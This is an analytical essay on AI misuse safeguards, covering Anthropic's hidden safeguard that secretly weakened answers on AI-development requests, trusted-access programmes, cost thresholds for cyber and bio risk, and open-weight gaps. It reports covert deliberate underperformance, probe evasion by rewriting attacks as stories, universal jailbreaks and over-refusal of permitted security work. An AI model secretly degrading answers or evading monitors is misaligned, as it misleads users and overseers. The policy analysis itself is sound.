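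### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a secret safeguard. Most of Fable's filters visibly passed flagged requests to an older model. But when Fable detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

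AI researchers objected within hours. The next day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and developers using Anthropic's programming interface would get a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for making a safeguard invisible. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time, but that it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

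This reasoning is much like Facebook's, and it may well be right about the number of false positives. But a hidden false positive can do far more harm than a visible one. Suppose a researcher who sees a fallback loses five minutes switching to another tool, while one who unknowingly follows weakened advice loses eight hours on a failed experiment. One hidden mistake then does as much harm as 96 visible ones, so the hidden safeguard is better for researchers only if it makes less than 1/96 as many mistakes as the visible one.

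The policy also affected researchers whose requests Fable never flagged. If Fable gave them a poor answer, they couldn't tell whether it was a mistake or deliberate, so they had to check more of its work. Users also can't report a false positive they don't know about. Anthropic could have had people check a sample of flagged requests, but it still wouldn't have had user complaints to alert it to errors.

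Making the safeguard visible didn't satisfy critics who opposed the rule itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while holding back others.

Operators can also tell users about a block without explaining what triggered it. This gives attackers some feedback, since they can keep trying until they are no longer blocked, but it lets honest users switch tools or ask for a review.

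### How long secrecy lasts

Anthropic disclosed that its safeguard existed and hid only when it was applied. A determined rival could probably have detected that too. Suppose the safeguard reduced the share of tasks Fable completed from 80% to 60%. Someone who ran about 80 tasks on the restricted subject and 80 equally difficult ones on another subject would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An AI company could run this test in an afternoon, but a student who asks one question can't tell whether the safeguard affected the answer. Secrecy may therefore hide the safeguard's use from honest users but not from well-organised attackers.

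A phisher can test Facebook's hidden blocks by sending a message to a second account and checking whether it arrives. Stein and colleagues recommend interfering with such tests, but Facebook can do so only if it recognises the test account.

Secrecy can make evasion harder. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, spammers who couldn't test their messages needed up to five times as many innocent words to get past the filter.

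Stein and colleagues also recommend features that are hard to fake, which don't depend on secrecy. When phishers started disguising their text, Facebook paid more attention to internet addresses, which forced the phishers to use networks of hijacked computers.

### Meta's cross-check list

Platforms can also protect selected users from false positives. Meta did this with a programme called cross-check. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the programme had covered about 5.8 million users in 2020, including politicians, celebrities and journalists. When Meta's software or reviewers flagged a post by one of these users as breaking the rules, Meta generally left it up and sent it for further review.

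The Oversight Board examined the programme at Meta's request and published its findings in December 2022. It accepted that some posts need a second review. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement decisions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

But harmful posts stayed up during the extra review, which took more than five days on average and 222 days in one case. In 2019, a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent, and more than 50 million people saw them before Meta took them down. Meta didn't disable his account, although that was its normal penalty.

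The Board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check mainly to serve its business interests, although Meta had told the Board that the program was meant to protect human rights. Meta also hadn't measured whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate.

The cost rule supports the extra review but not leaving the posts up in the meantime. If an account has a million followers, wrongly removing a post harms more people, but so does leaving up a harmful one. If both harms are 1,000 times as large, the threshold for removal stays the same. A correct decision matters more, however, so Meta should spend more on reviewing such posts. Until it has reviewed them, it should hide them at least as quickly as anyone else's.

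The Board recommended hiding posts that appeared to be serious violations until they had been reviewed. It also wanted Meta to separate business partners from people whose speech matters for human rights, remove repeat offenders from the programme and publicly mark some of the protected accounts. Meta accepted many of the recommendations at least in part, but declined to mark accounts because it feared this would make them targets. Gmail's exemption for political campaigns avoids some of these problems because its criteria are public and it has a limit on complaints.

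### Access programmes for AI models

AI companies give exemptions to users who can show who they are and why they need an exemption. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic launched its own programme in April. The table shows the terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's current rules.

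| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None |
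| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking code and fixes | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Not stated |

Independent researchers get more from Anthropic's Defense Access than from OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, so someone working alone can use it for defensive work with fewer interruptions. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some of OpenAI's models, but individuals who use GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra still get the standard safeguards.

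The stricter tiers require more evidence. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must name its leader, state its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also prove its skill with professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and have at least two certified testers.

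By default, Anthropic lets approved organisations test only their own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service. Each approval should take about a week. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in products or services for customers, and refers companies that want to use it this way to a partner programme.

Some requests are blocked in every tier. In its approval email, Anthropic (2026) warns users that its classifiers will still block ransomware development. It also gives them a form for reporting false positives, because the looser filters sometimes block permitted work.

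Anthropic expects its approval process to wrongly reject some eligible applicants, who can apply again after seven days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a quick approval, in which Claude blocked a security researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them the same afternoon, but this was in the programme's early weeks, when it had only one level of access.

Biologists have had fewer options. In August, Anthropic said Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, and that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now. Mythos 5.1, released in September, has safeguards designed to support life-science work, but Anthropic offers it only through trusted access.

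OpenAI's application rules require applicants for its biology programme to belong to an organisation and have a research purpose that fits the company's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. A biologist without an institution therefore can't use either programme, though an independent security researcher can get the lowest tier of access.

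### Stolen and bought accounts

Exemptions give criminals a reason to steal trusted accounts. Stein and colleagues found that stolen Facebook accounts were more valuable than fake ones because other users already trusted them, and that attackers used them more carefully. A stolen account with Red Team Access could be worth much more, since the thief could use it to ask for exploits. The theft would be hard to notice because the real owner asks for exploits too.

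Anthropic tries to limit the damage with security requirements. Holders of Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. From December 15, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in this tier. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

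OpenAI's terms for trusted access make customers share the risk. A customer must cover third-party claims if anyone uses its approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. As with refunds for scam victims, this gives the party that can prevent the loss a reason to do so. But a large bank can bear that risk more easily than a firm with two testers.

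An attacker could also get approval by setting up or buying a real security firm. Requiring certified testers and a year in business makes this slow and expensive, which should deter most criminals but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service. That is one reason to keep monitoring people after approving them.

### Privacy and exclusion

Monitoring requires approved users to give up some privacy. Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse, though organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Applicants must show a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie. The verification company Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

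Some people think asking for identity documents is too much. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Congnitive Diversion Research in Adversarial Intelligence*, a researcher hesitates to hand them over because OpenAI might still not permit the planned work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling applicants whether it would allow a project before asking for documents.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was working on. It found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for approval and sending in his passport to protect his own service, so he confirmed and fixed the problem with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Anthropic says that nobody needs special access for everyday secure development, so this was probably a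 false positive that shouldn't have required an exemption. The episode also supports his complaint that criminals can use an open model without asking anyone.

Access can also depend on how people pay for a model. In a forum thread called *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a customer of the coding tool Cursor asked to join Anthropic's programme and was told that only enterprise teams could join through Cursor.

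Foreign researchers face an extra obstacle because the US government influences who gets the least restricted models. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations, while still negotiating with the government about its international partners. Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A team testing a European power grid would therefore need the US government's involvement to get the most suitable safeguards.

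People without an exemption may be worse off than if the programme didn't exist. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with exploits, and 50 of them are criminals. The company approves 760 of the 950 legitimate users and mistakenly approves one criminal. Only 0.13% of approved users are criminals, so it makes sense to trust them. But among the other 239 people, the share of criminals has risen from 5% to about 20%. Under the cost rule, the company now has reason to be stricter with all of them, including the 190 legitimate users who were turned down, couldn't qualify or didn't want to submit a passport.

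## Do the lessons of fraud and spam hold for AI safety?

Banks and email providers have fought adapting attackers for decades, so AI companies have good reason to learn from them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, already discusses fraud rings, disinformation and jailbreaks together. But how far the experience carries over depends on five premises:

1. Attackers adapt to AI safeguards as they do to fraud filters.
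2. Operators can put a price on both kinds of error.
3. Misses eventually come to light.
4. A block denies the attacker something.
5. Identity helps to separate good users from bad ones who ask the same question.

Attackers clearly do adapt. The other premises hold only in part, and generally better for hacking than for biological weapons.

### Attackers who adapt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect hacking requests to its Gemini models. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks. When a Gemini model rewrote each attack once as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5%. A more elaborate method that learned from its failures did little better at evading the probe.

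Safeguards can still help by slowing attacks down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a safeguard as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 40 days. If getting past the safeguards adds another 60 days, and half of attackers would persist for 40 days but only a tenth for 100, the safeguards stop 80% of those who would have finished, even though a patient enough attacker could still get every answer.

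This resembles the burden of disguise in fraud, but one person can bear it for everyone by publishing a jailbreak. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a weapons project is slow. A developer who responded within a month would be in time. A bank has no grace period, since a thief with a working method starts taking money at once. An AI company has none either if a few answers are enough to do serious harm, and Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make in such cases.

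### Pricing a catastrophe

If wrongly blocking a request costs $1 and missing a harmful one costs $1,000, the cost rule is to block when the probability of abuse is above about 0.1%. If a miss costs $10 billion, the threshold is one in 10 billion. There are about 8 billion people in the world, so a company that followed the rule and knew only that one of them wanted to build a weapon would have to block everybody.

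Attributing the whole catastrophe to one answer is a mistake, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it without getting caught. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the chances of getting through each stage and count only the harm that AI adds.

Suppose a model's help raises an attacker's chance of planning the attack correctly from 30% to 90%, and the chance of completing all the other stages is one in 10,000. The help then raises the chance of a successful attack from 3 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. Multiplying the added 6 in 100,000 by $10 billion gives an expected cost of $600,000 for a miss, so the threshold is about one in 600,000. If nine in ten attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, the expected cost falls to $60,000 and the threshold rises to one in 60,000.

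In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) guesses that about three in 10 million biologists with a laboratory PhD and the ability to make a virus would try to do so in a given year. If that is also the chance that a biologist's question comes from an attacker, the question falls below the threshold and the company should answer it. The company should block a question that seems 100 times as likely to come from an attacker.

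### How uncertain the numbers are

But this result depends heavily on the chance of getting through the other stages. If that chance is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the threshold drops to one in 6 million, and the company should block the average biologist.

The $10 billion figure may also be far too low. Righetti assumes that an epidemic started by an attacker would kill about 2.5 million people. At the $8.75 million per life that the report uses, those deaths would be a loss of about $22 trillion. That would lower the threshold from one in 60,000 to about one in 130 million.

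Righetti's own model has six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how many the virus would kill. Righetti applies it to an AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. In the central estimate, the system raises the number of people able to make a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group from 0.15% to about 1%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

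The 90% range for the annual chance with AI coaching runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without coaching. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimate with coaching was 0.6%, somewhat lower than Righetti's, but they were also very unsure.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. It covered 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

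That result weakens the sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. More evidence has appeared since, but a test of troubleshooting doesn't show that a novice could make a virus. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) explains that AI's contribution is hard to measure because biological data vary and hands-on skill matters. Anterola and colleagues also found too little evidence on biology to support a numerical limit.

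The numbers are therefore too uncertain to set a threshold for biology, but they help identify which questions to worry about. If a school textbook already answers a question, a model's answer adds almost no harm, however many people an epidemic might kill. Detailed help with growing a dangerous virus may add a lot, and even a very small chance of bad intent can justify blocking it. A filter should therefore block questions based on how much harm an answer would add rather than on their subject. Anthropic moved in this direction in August when it let Fable 5 answer everyday biology questions but not virology questions.

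Safeguards can also be added at the other stages. The experts in the survey estimated an annual risk of 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two measures. But far fewer people order DNA than ask questions about biology, so checks on orders should bother fewer legitimate users.

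The harm from hacking is easier to estimate in dollars because most of it resembles fraud. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. About 73% of that increase would come from phishing, email scams against businesses and common malware, which cause many limited losses. The estimate depends on their own assumptions and on a baseline of $500 billion that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

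### Choosing a threshold without dollar figures

Developers can choose a threshold without explicitly estimating how bad a catastrophe would be. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimises a weighted total of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because attacks are rare, these weights still imply that one miss is much worse than one false positive. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a miss is about 10,000 times as bad.

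In this weighting, a false positive on a harmless security question counts only one twenty-fifth as much as one on ordinary traffic. This treats both groups of users equally if ordinary requests are 25 times as common as security questions. If security questions are more common than that, a security worker's wasted time counts for less than other people's. In tests, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

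Other developers act on scores above 0.5. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would suit an operator who thought false positives and missed harmful items were equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two widely used safety classifiers had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. Even 0.1 is only a starting point, because F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is and depends on how many harmful items the test contains.

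### Misses that nobody sees

A bank learns which frauds it missed when cardholders dispute charges, but an AI company may never find out that its model answered a dangerous question. As Righetti notes, no one has yet started an epidemic as an act of terrorism, so there are no past cases to learn from. Victims of hacking usually notice eventually, but they may be unable to tell whether the attacker used an AI model.

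AI companies therefore have to estimate misses by paying people to attack their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose continuing this after launch and rewarding testers who get through. They also propose a separate test of how quickly a banned user can open another account. These tests measure how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not how many people are trying. Their results also depend on testers thinking of the methods real attackers would use.

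Unlike banks, which hear mostly about the fraud they missed, AI companies hear mostly about the work their filters interrupted. An AI company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, even if misses do more harm than interruptions.

### When another model would answer

A thief blocked at one shop still has to get past the checks at the next, but someone whom Fable 5 refuses can download a model that has no working safeguards. When the non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

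How much a block achieves therefore depends on how far open-weight models are behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had the hacking ability of the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor in the summer, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown again.

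Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this progress has made the debate about restricting Anthropic's strongest models irrelevant. Some evidence supports that view. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them, at a cost of about $1,000 each. When Anthropic investigated the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, the models that could find the same vulnerabilities included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so blocking that request on Fable 5 denied an attacker very little.

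Some blocks are still useful. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. An attacker who needs those extra abilities has to wait, and AISI argues that defenders can use the time to prepare. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws if the people responsible act on the warning.

Delay also helps in biology, although knowledge of how to make a virus, unlike a software exploit, doesn't become useless after a patch. Righetti's central estimate is that keeping that kind of AI coaching out of reach for six months would prevent about $50 billion in harm. That assumes blocking it in closed models is enough to keep it out of reach.

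If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, by about January 2027 one will match the hacking abilities Fable 5 had in June 2026. Anthropic would then have little reason to keep blocking requests because of those abilities, though it might still need to restrict what newer versions can do. A company could check every few months whether open-weight models can do what it blocks, and drop the blocks that no longer deny attackers anything.

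### What identity can show

Account age helps a bank tell customers from thieves, but an AI company often has to distinguish between two people who ask the same question from equally ordinary accounts. For penetration testing, the company can tell them apart by asking for proof of authorisation.

In biology, credentials may be a poor test of trustworthiness, because a PhD and a university post show research skill, and making a weapon also takes skill. Righetti estimates that, among people able to make a virus, laboratory biologists are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, though both rates are tiny and very uncertain. Identity checks may therefore work more by deterring people who know that the company could trace a dangerous request to them than by selecting trustworthy people.

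Checks would also have to be very good. Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a trusted-access programme would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of the harm under public access. In the earlier example, where the company mistakenly approved one of 50 criminals, 2% of the harm would remain if all the criminals were equally dangerous, which is still above the target.

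The 1.5% goal is rough because it depends on uncertain numbers. To check whether a real programme meets it, an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass, thieves take over approved accounts and misuse escapes monitoring. Checking for connections between accounts may also help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* points out that investigators can't find a coordinated fraud ring by reading isolated messages, and the same is true of attackers who divide a project among several accounts.

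### Are AI companies too strict or too lax?

People who think AI companies block too much can point to the way cautious assumptions compound. If a company calculates a risk by multiplying six estimates, and doubles each one to be safe, the result is 64 times as high. Clymer and colleagues, who favour careful risk estimates, warn that overly conservative ones amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

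Risk estimates can also omit a model's benefits. Anterola and colleagues don't count the attacks that defenders prevent with AI, and they acknowledge that this overstates the net harm. The $1 cost of a wrong block may also be far too low. If a filter slows down the development of a vaccine, people could die because of the delay, so the cost rule may have to account for catastrophic losses from wrongly blocking a request as well as from wrongly allowing one.

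Some people expect competition for customers to make companies block too little. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which companies feel pressure to match the rival with the weakest safeguards.

Counting only the harm a model adds beyond available alternatives can lead companies to drop useful safeguards. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and each correctly reasons that an attacker it blocks will use the other's. Each concludes that its own filter achieves nothing and removes it, although the two filters together would have denied the attacker help. The comparison is sound when the alternative is a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw it. It is much weaker when the alternative is a competitor's model, because the competitor could also tighten its safeguards.

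The record so far doesn't fully support either side. In April 2026, OpenAI's safety policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability that could trigger safeguards. Yet two months later, Anthropic gave Fable 5 its widest safety margin. Fear of a public failure or of government action may have outweighed the inconvenience to customers. Anthropic has since loosened the filters, as one would expect from either better classifiers or commercial pressure.

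Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard to limit the race. Any model that can complete the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards, whichever company made it. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this threshold. No authority can enforce such a rule yet, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, penalises a company only for breaking its own policy.

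A common minimum would also need to define what counts as a stronger safeguard. If it required only a low miss rate, a company could comply by blocking nearly all security work. Requiring companies to publish the false positive rate on the same test, including the rate for security professionals, would show whether a company was doing this. Open-weight models would need a different rule, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. The main decision for those models is whether to release the weights at all.
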